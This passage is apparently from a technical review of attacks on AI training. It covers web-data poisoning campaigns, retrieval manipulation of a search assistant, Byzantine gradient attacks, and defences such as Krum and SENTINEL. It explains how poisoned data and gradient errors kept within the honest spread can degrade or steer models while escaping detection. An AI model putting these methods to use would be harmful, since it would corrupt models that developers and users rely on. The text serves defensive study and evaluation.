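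0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the planted text made only a modest difference. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and most of the page was someone else's writing. The team suggests that developers remove comments before filtering or filter them separately.

The 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled, and it assumes that the attacker comments on every page that has comments. That would be hard, because only about 23% of those pages allowed posting without an account. The team also posted nothing on live sites, so they couldn't measure how much moderators and spam filters would remove. Other pipelines may give different results, and AI companies' own crawlers may not behave like Common Crawl's. Adverts failed as another route into the corpus. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in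 Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page.

Untargeted poisoning would require far more text than an attacker could plant. Poisoning 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus takes 100 billion tokens, or 2 billion comments of about 50 tokens each. About 4% of planted comments survive extraction and filtering, so the attacker would have to post around 50 billion. By comparison, twelve years of crawling gave the CuraWeb team only 41.4 billion distinct documents.

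The study trained models on poisoned text to make them favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. At the highest rate, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. The gap fell to under three percentage points after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The study did not test whether poisoning made the models less capable in general.

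They also tested synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages into cleaner prose before training. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. However, rewriting doesn't filter out false statements, because an accurate paraphrase preserves them.

### Campaigns to make models worse

Nightshade, released in January 2024, is a tool that makes barely visible changes to images. Artists apply it before posting their work to make the images harder for AI systems to learn from. Zhang and colleagues cite a report of 250,000 downloads in the first five days. They also cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a particular prompt. Damage to one prompt is closer to a targeted attack than to general degradation. Later researchers found that protections of this kind weaken once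 developers adapt their training or process the images first.

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, targets AI systems in general. Its organizers write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). They supply text and code with deliberate errors and ask website owners to feed it to AI companies' crawlers. An anonymous member told *The Register* that the organizers work for major US AI companies.

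A Reddit community called r/poisonai also began in January 2026. Its members post invented news, such as a US Food and Drug Administration ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes the aim as getting models to absorb such stories, to show how readily they present falsehoods as fact. By August the community had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit has taken no action against it, saying it is clearly satire.

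Other tools, such as the "tarpits" Nepenthes and Iocaine, are mainly meant to waste crawlers' time by leading them into an endless maze of computer-generated pages. Some of that text can also end up in a training corpus.

Follower counts are a poor guide to how many people serve poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, which did not include r/poisonai, and identified 3,312 about actions against AI. Only 151 of these involved data poisoning, with Nightshade counted separately. In Poison Fountain's own Reddit community, the project's developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author.

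### What has reached a corpus

Zhang and colleagues then searched Common Crawl for the output of these tools, checking eight web addresses where people had said they were serving generated text. Six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained output from three of them: 14 documents from Poison Fountain, 495 from Nepenthes and 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit. Two other sites, run by Iocaine's developer, contributed 4,353 more.

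That makes 4,917 documents. Poisoning 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would take about 12,000 times as many. The true number of captured documents is probably higher, since some sites may serve such text without announcing it, and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

Deduplication reduced the 179 captures from the blogger's tarpit to 55 distinct documents, because the tarpit showed the same few pages under many addresses. It removed only 16 of the 525 captures from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes.

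The researchers tested the effect of filtering by running samples through reconstructions of three public pipelines. The table shows the share of documents that remained after filtering.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

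Poison Fountain's text passed two of the pipelines more often than ordinary pages did, at least partly because these pipelines keep English text and only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. If all the ordinary pages that passed were in English, about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. By that estimate, FineWeb removed the poison more often than ordinary English pages, and C4 removed both at about the same rate.

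Filters for computer code did much worse. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from the code-sharing site GitHub. The filters can't distinguish the two, but this doesn't show that the poison is in any code corpus. StarCoder2's data come from public code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there.

Three people checked 322 of the poison documents by hand and found at least one error in only 68% of them. Six language models did poorly at the same job. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92. A developer who relies on a similar model to score factual accuracy may miss many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest also checking where the data come from,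 which doesn't depend on judging how convincing a page looks.

The researchers found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a published training corpus, after searching two of its crawls, which together contain more than 443 million documents. They trained no models on any of this material, so they measured only how far it gets into training data.

### A fooled search assistant and a weaker model

The campaigns' best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search assistant told users that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai had made the story up. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the assistant cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated report from ABC News. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the assistant.

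This was a failure of retrieval. When a user asks a question, a search assistant looks up web pages and gives them to a model that is already trained. The model summarizes the pages, and its weights stay the same. Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo uses models from companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. DuckDuckGo therefore could not have fixed the answer by retraining them.

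Planted text that people often describe as poisoned training data may instead reach a chatbot through retrieval from the web. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a fake ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later, which points to retrieval, because developers don't normally retrain a large model overnight. Manipulating retrieval also takes very little text. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research in which 13 retrieved words were often enough to make AI agents produce spam. So few words can have this much influence because the model may be reading only a handful of pages, whereas in training they would be a few among trillions.

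No published measurement shows that Poison Fountain, r/poisonai or the tarpits have made any trained language model less capable. The evidence for Nightshade comes from controlled experiments on image generators and doesn't show that the images artists post have damaged a commercial model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for an Israeli security institute, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of the four cases in its summary involves a large language model losing general ability. The cases are the Tay chatbot, which users corrupted through conversation in 2016, the Wikipedia and LAION manipulations, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a study of drug dosing.

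The campaigns could still have had an effect that nobody has measured, because AI companies rarely publish their training data and have little reason to announce that a protest worked. But a noticeable drop in general ability is unlikely, given how little material has turned up in public crawls.

### Who gets hurt

Poison Fountain's supporters argue that regulation has come too late because the technology has already spread worldwide. "What's left is weapons", the anonymous member told *The Register*. Artists who use Nightshade object more narrowly to companies training on their work without permission.

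Critics doubt that poisoning serves the campaigners' causes. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate models successfully but finds it hard to regard this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large companies filter their data, so the damage may instead fall on hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose systems often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

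A study described by AIhub gives some support to this worry. Researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. False claims about one subject can therefore mislead patients and other users who ask about it, even when the claims are far too rare to make the model noticeably worse overall.

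Developers with small corpora are also more exposed, because the same amount of bad text makes up a larger share of their data. The HalfLife team raises this concern about groups building models for languages with little text online.

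## Corrupted updates from computers that share the training

A worker in a shared run sends gradients straight into the update, whereas text on a web page has to pass a developer's filters before a model trains on it. If the run simply averages the workers' gradients, a single Byzantine worker can set the average to any value.

Suppose three workers are training a model that has just one weight. The two honest workers compute gradients of 1.0 and 1.2. The third wants the average to be −5, so it sends −17.2:

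(1.0 + 1.2 − 17.2) / 3 = −5

The weight now moves in the wrong direction, and more than four times as far as the honest gradients would have moved it. Counting some workers more than others doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one Byzantine worker can choose the result of any weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero coefficient. To hit an exact target, that worker must know what the others sent, which the proof allows. Without that knowledge, it could still spoil the step by sending any huge value.

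### The median and Krum

The median of the three gradients is 1.0, and it stays between 1.0 and 1.2 whatever the attacker sends. In larger groups, the median stays within the range of the honest workers' gradients as long as more than half the workers are honest. Taking the median is the simplest form of robust aggregation, which means combining updates by a rule that limits the influence of any small group of workers. For a real model, the server can take the median separately for each weight.

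Other rules judge each worker's gradient as a whole. One such rule picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two attackers can defeat it together. One sends a gradient so far from the rest that it shifts the group's average, and the other sends a gradient near the new average, so the rule picks it.

Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant gradients. With n workers, of which up to f may be Byzantine, it gives each gradient gᵢ a score:

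score(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 gradients nearest to gᵢ

Krum then uses the gradient with the lowest score. The guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so tolerating one attacker needs at least five workers. With five workers, four are honest and each score uses the two nearest gradients.

| Gradient sent | Two nearest gradients | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
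| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.25 |
| −17.2 (attacker) | 0.9 and 1.0 | 658.85 |

Krum picks 1.0, close to the honest average of 1.1.

Robust rules can add computation and reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Krum compares every pair of workers, so its computation grows with the square of their number, and it keeps only one gradient. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) compared rules on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, with 1,000 participants holding different mixtures of images. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients, reached 86.2%. Practitioners generally prefer MultiKrum, although nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) published a proof in *Byzantine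 Machine Learning*.

Krum's original guarantee also depends on how much the honest workers' gradients vary. Each worker computes its gradient on different examples, so the results scatter around the true gradient. With 20 workers and four attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical scatter to be less than about a tenth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the scatter. But as training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero and the scatter generally doesn't, so the condition eventually fails.

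### Errors inside the honest spread

Suppose the attacker in the five-worker example sends 0.95 instead of −17.2. Its two nearest neighbours are then 0.9 and 1.0, which gives it a score of 0.005, and Krum picks it. The resulting step is about 14% shorter than the honest average would give. The error is small, but no reasonable outlier test would reject 0.95.

No rule for combining updates can remove this problem entirely. For example, at most two of ten workers are malicious, and eight workers send 0 while two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, the correct average is 0. If they are honest and two of the workers that sent 0 are malicious, the correct average is 2/8, or 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its answer will be wrong in at least one.

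Bareilles and colleagues state the general limit. Call the spread s the root-mean-square distance of the honest gradients from their own average. In the worst case, any robust rule misses that average by at least

s · √( f / (n − 2f) )

The formula gives the following for 100 workers:

| Malicious workers | Smallest possible worst-case error, as a multiple of the honest spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
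| 10 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.71 |
| 45 | 2.12 |

The formula fails when half the workers are malicious, because colluding attackers can then pose as the honest group, so the literature assumes an honest majority. When fewer than a third of the workers are malicious, the usual form of MultiKrum has a worst-case error at least twice the general limit.

In 2019, Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg exploited this weakness in an attack known as "A Little Is Enough". As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, the malicious workers all send the average of the honest workers' gradients plus a small error scaled to how much those gradients vary.

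Such errors matter because they point the same way at every step and so add up, while the random noise in honest updates partly cancels. If each step has random noise of size σ and a constant error b, then after T steps at learning rate η, the noise has moved a weight by roughly ησ√T and the error has moved it by ηbT. When b is a tenth of σ, the error has moved the weight ten times as far as the noise after 10,000 steps.

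The honest gradient grows as the weight moves away from the minimum, and the drift stops when that gradient balances the error. As with poisoned data, the damage is worst in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

### Phones, banks and slow clients

Most experiments on Byzantine workers come from federated learning, where the participants are phones or organizations that train on their own data. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that earlier papers greatly exaggerated the danger by assuming that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the participants. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean compromising 250 million phones. They consider 0.01% realistic for an attacker who breaks into phones and changes the updates, and 0.1% for one who can only feed the phones bad data.

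Their argument is partly economic. The attacker would have to buy or infect the phones, avoid detection by anti-malware services and keep up with changes to the training software. A team able to do all that could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

With plain averaging and 0.01% of participants sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. Poisoned data from 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on Purchase. For a third dataset, of handwritten characters, the paper is inconsistent, reporting a drop in accuracy from manipulated updates of 10 points in one place and about 2 in another.

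These results don't contradict the three-worker example, because the server chose only 25 to 50 participants per round and so rarely chose an attacker. If 0.01% of participants are malicious and the server chooses 50 per round, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production rounds can have up to 5,000 participants, and an attacker would then appear in about two rounds out of five. They also score each run by its best accuracy in any round, which can hide a collapse near the end. Their evidence that plain averaging is safe is therefore weaker than it first appears.

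The evidence for simple defences is better. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a set limit before averaging the updates. In the three-worker example, a limit of 1.2 would turn −17.2 into −1.2, and the average would be 0.33, which is too small but in the right direction. This rule and more elaborate ones generally kept the accuracy loss below one point even when 1% of participants were malicious.

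Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a slow attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious. The attack did not affect MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Norm bounding lost a little under five points, so small errors can add up when a defence limits only their size.

When the participants are a few dozen banks or hospitals, the paper finds that poisoned data has no effect. It dismisses manipulated updates in this setting because the institutions have contracts and professionally maintained systems. Those are reasons to doubt that anyone would attack this way, but the paper doesn't measure how much damage such an attack could do.

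Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, report a much more alarming result for semi-asynchronous federated learning. At regular intervals, the server combines whatever updates have arrived, without waiting for every participant, so slow participants send updates based on old versions of the model. This makes honest updates differ more from one another, and a harmful one is easier to mistake for a late one.

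The experiments used three image datasets and 60 participants, 12 of them malicious. Across eight defences, the attack lowered accuracy by 8 to 78 percentage points. Six older attacks often lowered it by less than two points. The attackers knew nothing about the defences or the honest participants' data, but they shared information with each other and could see how often everyone took part.

Both papers can be right, because they differ in three ways:

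- Pang and colleagues gave the attacker 20% of the participants, which is 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic for this kind of attack.
- The malicious participants sent an update every round, and honest ones took up to six rounds. From the stated speeds, the attackers supplied nearly two fifths of the updates in a typical round.
- Pang and colleagues started the attack after 100 or 200 rounds of clean training and measured accuracy at the end. Scoring the best round instead would have hidden most of the damage.

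A language model trained over the internet is more like the 60-participant experiment than like Gboard. It may have about a hundred workers, all active at nearly every step. Phone keyboards are fairly safe because an attacker would control only a small share of the phones, but an attacker could join this kind of run with several rented machines and control a larger share. However, both papers tested classifiers that are tiny by comparison, and neither measured the effect on a language model.

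### Turning a bad gradient into bad data

A developer could avoid these attacks by computing every gradient itself and accepting only data, not gradients, from outsiders. This helps less if attackers can craft data that produces the same harmful gradients.

Every training example produces some gradient, so anyone who can send gradients can do whatever a data poisoner can. In 2022, Sadegh Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the less obvious converse for convex settings, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl, so the two kinds of attack are equivalent there. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes the attacker in that result as knowing the model's weights and having data that resembles the victim's. The equivalence doesn't guarantee that a small amount of poisoned data will be enough, as Lu and colleagues' thresholds for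 logistic regression showed.

Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether data could do as much damage in neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. They used gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that can sometimes reconstruct a training example from the gradient it produced. They started from a harmful gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers and a typical network has far more weights than that.

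The attacker in these experiments knows the optimizer, the aggregation rule and the weights at every step. It doesn't see the batch, but it has other images from the same source. Most importantly, it makes new poison for every step.

When the attacker could send gradients directly, a 1% share was enough to hold a small network at chance accuracy, which is 10% for ten classes. This happened with both SGD and Adam, an optimizer closely related to the AdamW used for large language models. With poisoned images the result depended on the optimizer:

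| Training method | Effect of the poisoned images |
|---|---|
| SGD with plain averaging | At 1% poison, three of four runs diverged |
| SGD with MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% | At 5% poison, accuracy fell drastically |
| Adam with plain averaging | No collapse, but slower training and somewhat lower accuracy |

With Adam and no attack, the network reached its best accuracy, 67.1%, in its fourth pass through the data. At 1% poison, it needed five or six passes, and its best accuracy fell by less than one point. At 20%, it needed 17 to 34 passes, and its best accuracy fell by about five or six points. The paper suggests that training with Adam is harder to disrupt because Adam rescales the combined gradient, which makes training diverge less abruptly. Small vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, were also harder to damage.

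The 1% result and the thresholds of around 50% that Lu and colleagues found for similar networks come from different kinds of attack. Lu and colleagues fixed their poison before training began, and it had to hold the network at a chosen set of bad weights. In the 1% result, the attacker watches the network and adjusts the poison after each step. A stranger who posts text on the web can't do this, but a participant in an open training project might be able to, if they supply data throughout the run and can see the current weights.

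El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, restrict the attacker further. It can't change the examples at all, only their labels, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail. The model is logistic regression with two classes, and the gradient from an example with features x and label y is

(p − y) · x

where p is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. Flipping y between 0 and 1 shifts that gradient by exactly x, in one direction or the other, so the attacker can only combine shifts that the existing examples happen to offer.

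Even so, control over less than 25% of the examples was enough to bring accuracy close to random guessing. For this, the attacker relied on seeing the model and everyone's data, and it chose the labels again on every pass. For a given number of flips, it did more damage by choosing which labels to flip from a larger pool than by flipping every label in a smaller one. With control over less than about 10% of the data, the attacks did little to destabilize the results. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suspect that larger models are more vulnerable, but they did not test any.

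### Checking workers in a pipeline

All the aggregation rules above need several estimates of the same gradient, which the stages of a pipeline don't provide. Even workers running the same layers process different text, so averaging their activations would mix unrelated sentences.

Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that a false activation affects every later layer on the forward pass and then the gradients of all layers on the backward pass, while a false activation gradient affects only the earlier layers. Activations are also much larger than their gradients, which leaves room for bigger errors.

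Their system, SENTINEL, places trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps an exponential moving average of the values it sees:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · h̄ₜ

Here h̄ₜ is the average activation from a stage at step t, and β is a number below 1 that sets how slowly older values fade from the record. With β = 0.9, the newest value gets 10% of the weight and the existing record gets 90%. The verifier uses four measures of how far each worker's output is from this record, and compares these distances with the usual variation over recent steps. Workers whose outputs repeatedly fall outside the normal range are removed from the run, and an extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

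When a verifier flags a worker, it alerts the verifiers further along the chain, which then disregard suspicious values from that batch so that honest workers aren't blamed for earlier errors. On the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient, so training can continue.

In one test, the malicious workers sent out-of-date activations. Comparing each worker only with the average from the same step caught all of them, but 77% of the workers it flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25. With the moving average, the system made no mistakes and the final loss was 3.83, about the same as without an attack. Recomputing each worker's output would be more reliable, but it would halve the speed of training.

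The main experiments trained a 600-million-parameter model of the Llama 3 design on 128 workers for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, though only some of them attacked at any one time. The final loss was 3.82 without an attack and 11.76 when malicious workers sent zeros in place of activations without any checks. A model that gives every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would have almost exactly the latter loss. A worker might also send zeros without meaning harm, to get paid without doing the calculation. With SENTINEL running, the loss returned to normal.

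Dolatabadi and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged workers who are really malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious workers flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SENTINEL scored above 90% on 16 of the 24 attacks tested separately, scored between 85% and 89% on four, and missed the other four completely. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that scores were consistently above 90%. The next table shows harder tests, in which different workers used different attacks.

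| Model and data | F1 score | Final loss with attack and SENTINEL | Final loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, 0.6 billion parameters, C4 | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama 3 design, 0.6 billion, FineWeb | 86.7% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| Llama 4 design, 0.4 billion | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 1 billion | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama 3 design, 4 billion | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

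The largest model used 176 workers. Nearly a third of the malicious ones escaped detection, yet training stayed on course.

These tests fixed the number of malicious workers at each stage so that honest workers were always the majority. Random assignment would not guarantee this. If 32 of a run's 128 workers were malicious and the organizers assigned everyone at random to 16 stages of eight, at least one stage would lack an honest majority about 84% of the time. Stages with more workers make this much less likely. The system also doesn't protect the averaging of gradients between model copies, so a complete defence needs a robust rule there too. Adding Krum, one such rule, raised the final loss on FineWeb from 3.827 to 3.873.

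### Whether missed attacks stay harmless

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that most attacks that SENTINEL misses do little damage. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it usually caught the ones that would have wrecked training. This is unsurprising, because larger errors do more harm and are easier to detect.

"Little damage" here means little compared with a ruined run. The four attacks that SENTINEL missed completely, all on gradients, ended with losses between 3.89 and 3.99, compared with 3.82 without an attack. The worst raised the loss by 0.17, which increases perplexity by about 19%. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because when the team repeated two other attacked runs with five random seeds each, the losses varied by less than 0.01. A developer who wanted a competitive model would care about a difference of this size, even though the loss curve showed no sign of a ruined run.

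The paper proves a limit on the harm when every undetected error stays below the detection threshold. Training then ends up near a point where the loss is flat, and its possible distance from that point is proportional to the threshold. This matches the balance described earlier between honest gradients and a constant error. The limit rules out endless drift but allows a permanent loss of quality. The proof covers SGD with momentum and a fixed threshold, whereas the experiments used AdamW and an adaptive threshold.

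The experiments are too short to show how the harm develops. They lasted 5,000 steps, the first 1,000 with honest workers only, and K2-Horizon's largest run was 90 times as long. At 5,000 steps a model is still learning quickly, so a higher loss may only mean that the attacked model will reach the same quality later. The gap could also persist, or widen as honest gradients shrink and the tolerated errors make up more of each update. Distinguishing these outcomes would require continuing both attacked and clean runs until the clean model has nearly stopped improving.

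## Sudden collapse of a run and recovery from it

A training run diverges when its loss climbs and doesn't come back down. A malicious worker can cause this by sending huge or false values, but large runs also come close to diverging without an attacker, so engineers already have routines for dealing with it.

### How a run diverges

Take a model with a single weight θ and the loss

L(θ) = ½hθ²

where h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The best value of θ is zero. The gradient is hθ, so one step of SGD with learning rate η gives

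θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηhθₖ = (1 − ηh)θₖ

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh. The weight shrinks towards zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηh to be between 0 and 2. With h = 1 and a starting weight of 1, the loss starts at 0.5 and training goes as follows:

| Learning rate | Weight after one, two and three steps | Loss after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | below 0.000001 |
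| 1.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | below 0.000001 |
| 2 | −1, 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | about 1,660 |

At a learning rate of 1.5, every step overshoots zero but lands closer to it than before. At 2.5, every step lands further away, where the gradient is larger, so the next step is longer.

A learning rate that is safe in one place can be too high where the loss curves more sharply, and in a real network the curvature changes as the weights move. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model of two weights whose product should equal 1. The learning rate was 0.95, so training was stable only where the curvature was below 2/0.95, or about 2.11. Training started at a curvature of 2.74, and the loss jumped from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps. The overshooting also moved the weights to a region with a curvature of 2.01, where the loss settled.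 An unstable step can therefore cause a temporary loss spike, though a high enough learning rate makes the same model diverge.

A single extreme gradient can move the weights into a steep region of the loss, even at a normally safe learning rate. With plain SGD, a gradient a thousand times longer than usual moves the weights a thousand times as far. Adam and AdamW reduce this effect by rescaling each step, but after a stretch of small gradients the rescaling makes the steps longer. In a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with about 10 million parameters, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that sustained periods above the optimizer's stability limit matched all seven loss spikes.

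The arithmetic can also fail. Chips do much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. In one common format the largest number is 65,504, and anything bigger overflows to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", which spreads to every later calculation that uses it and can soon turn all the weights into "not a number" too.

A newer 16-bit format, bfloat16, rarely overflows but rounds more coarsely. Between 512 and 1,024 it can store only multiples of 4. Suppose a model scores two possible next tokens at 799 and 801. The second should be about 7.4 times as likely as the first, but both scores round to 800, which makes the tokens equally likely.

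*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rounding can ruin a run that has looked healthy for most of its length. AdamW lets the scores of all tokens drift away from zero together. Only the differences between scores matter, so the drift would be harmless with exact arithmetic, but with bfloat16 the rounding errors grow along with the scores until the loss shoots up and never recovers. The team calls this a "time-bomb spike". In tests on 28-million-parameter models, the runs with the coarsest arithmetic in the final layer failed first, and those that used 32-bit numbers there stayed stable with all five random seeds. The team raised the learning rates above normal to produce the failures, and acknowledges that the findings may not fully carry over to larger models.

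### Loss spikes without an attacker

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Chen and colleagues point out that the same data did not cause a spike when the engineers replayed it from a different checkpoint. The spikes therefore came from a combination of the data and the state of the model.

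Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe a rougher run at Meta, of a 175-billion-parameter model. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. The loss also diverged several times, and the engineers responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They also tried switching to plain SGD, but progress soon stalled and they went back to AdamW. Before the run, they had left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because these seemed to cause gradient spikes in a smaller model.

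Spikes are still common, though some runs have far more than others. The *K2-Horizon* team counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. The table includes spikes in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

| Model size | Training steps | Spikes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 67 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 226 | 1 |
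| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 509 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 105 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 33 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 0.45 million | 376 | 40 |

The 7-billion and 32-billion models trained on identical batches in the same order, yet the smaller one had nearly five times as many spikes. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models also shared their batches, and their counts differed by a factor of seven. The data alone can't explain these differences. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one visible spike in a run of more than 17 trillion tokens, although its engineers did not use the same statistical definition. Spike counts vary so much between unattacked runs that they are weak evidence of an attack.

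Recent reports attribute spikes mostly to numerical precision and model design. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its spikes to low numerical precision and to activations with extreme values. The Step engineers found that rounding in their optimizer had probably caused several unrecoverable spikes in early experiments, and using more precise numbers stopped them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Spikes consistently occurred with extreme values in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make these values worse.

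Bad data is sometimes the cause. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to passages with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times. The team then removed every passage with fewer than 82 different tokens.

Harmless text can also set off a spike in a model that is already unstable. In one of Chen and colleagues' small models, the largest error during a spike came when the model failed to complete the word "Commandery". The loss on that token was 610, while guessing evenly among all tokens would have given about 11. When the team replaced the preceding "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. An engineer who inspected the batch might blame a harmless document for the spike.

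### A quiet phase before the collapse

Most of these failures happen by accident, but an attacker can also prepare a model so that one ordinary update ruins it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies models that keep learning from a stream of new data, as recommendation systems do. It assumes an attacker who sees the current weights and adapts the poison at every step.

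When the model takes a small step on a new batch, the clean loss changes by approximately

−η · ∇L(clean) · ∇L(batch)

The second dot stands for the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. They normally do, because a batch resembles the clean data, so the step lowers the clean loss. During the quiet phase, the attacker steers the weights until the gradients strongly oppose each other, while keeping accuracy close to normal. An update on the chosen batch then raises the clean loss sharply.

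The team first trained a ResNet-18 network normally on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps, reaching 83.38% accuracy. After 1,000 steps of the quiet phase, accuracy was still 82.09%. A single update on unaltered images then cut it to 27.66%. Without the quiet phase, one poisoned update lowered accuracy only to 72.07%.

The collapse to 27.66% comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker changed the participants' gradients directly. When the attacker could only make small changes to the images, the last update caused a drop of at most about 12 points. If the attacker could alter only a tenth of the images in each batch, the drop was two to six points, depending on the version of the attack.

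Tighter gradient clipping reduced the damage. The main result used a clipping limit of 10. The same attack left accuracy at about 70% with a limit of 1 and at 81% with a limit of 0.1, but tight clipping also slowed ordinary training.

The poison in this attack has to change at every step, so someone who only posts text on the web couldn't carry it out, but a participant in a shared run might be able to. The experiments used only small image classifiers. They measured accuracy immediately after the last update, so they don't show how quickly clean training would repair the damage.

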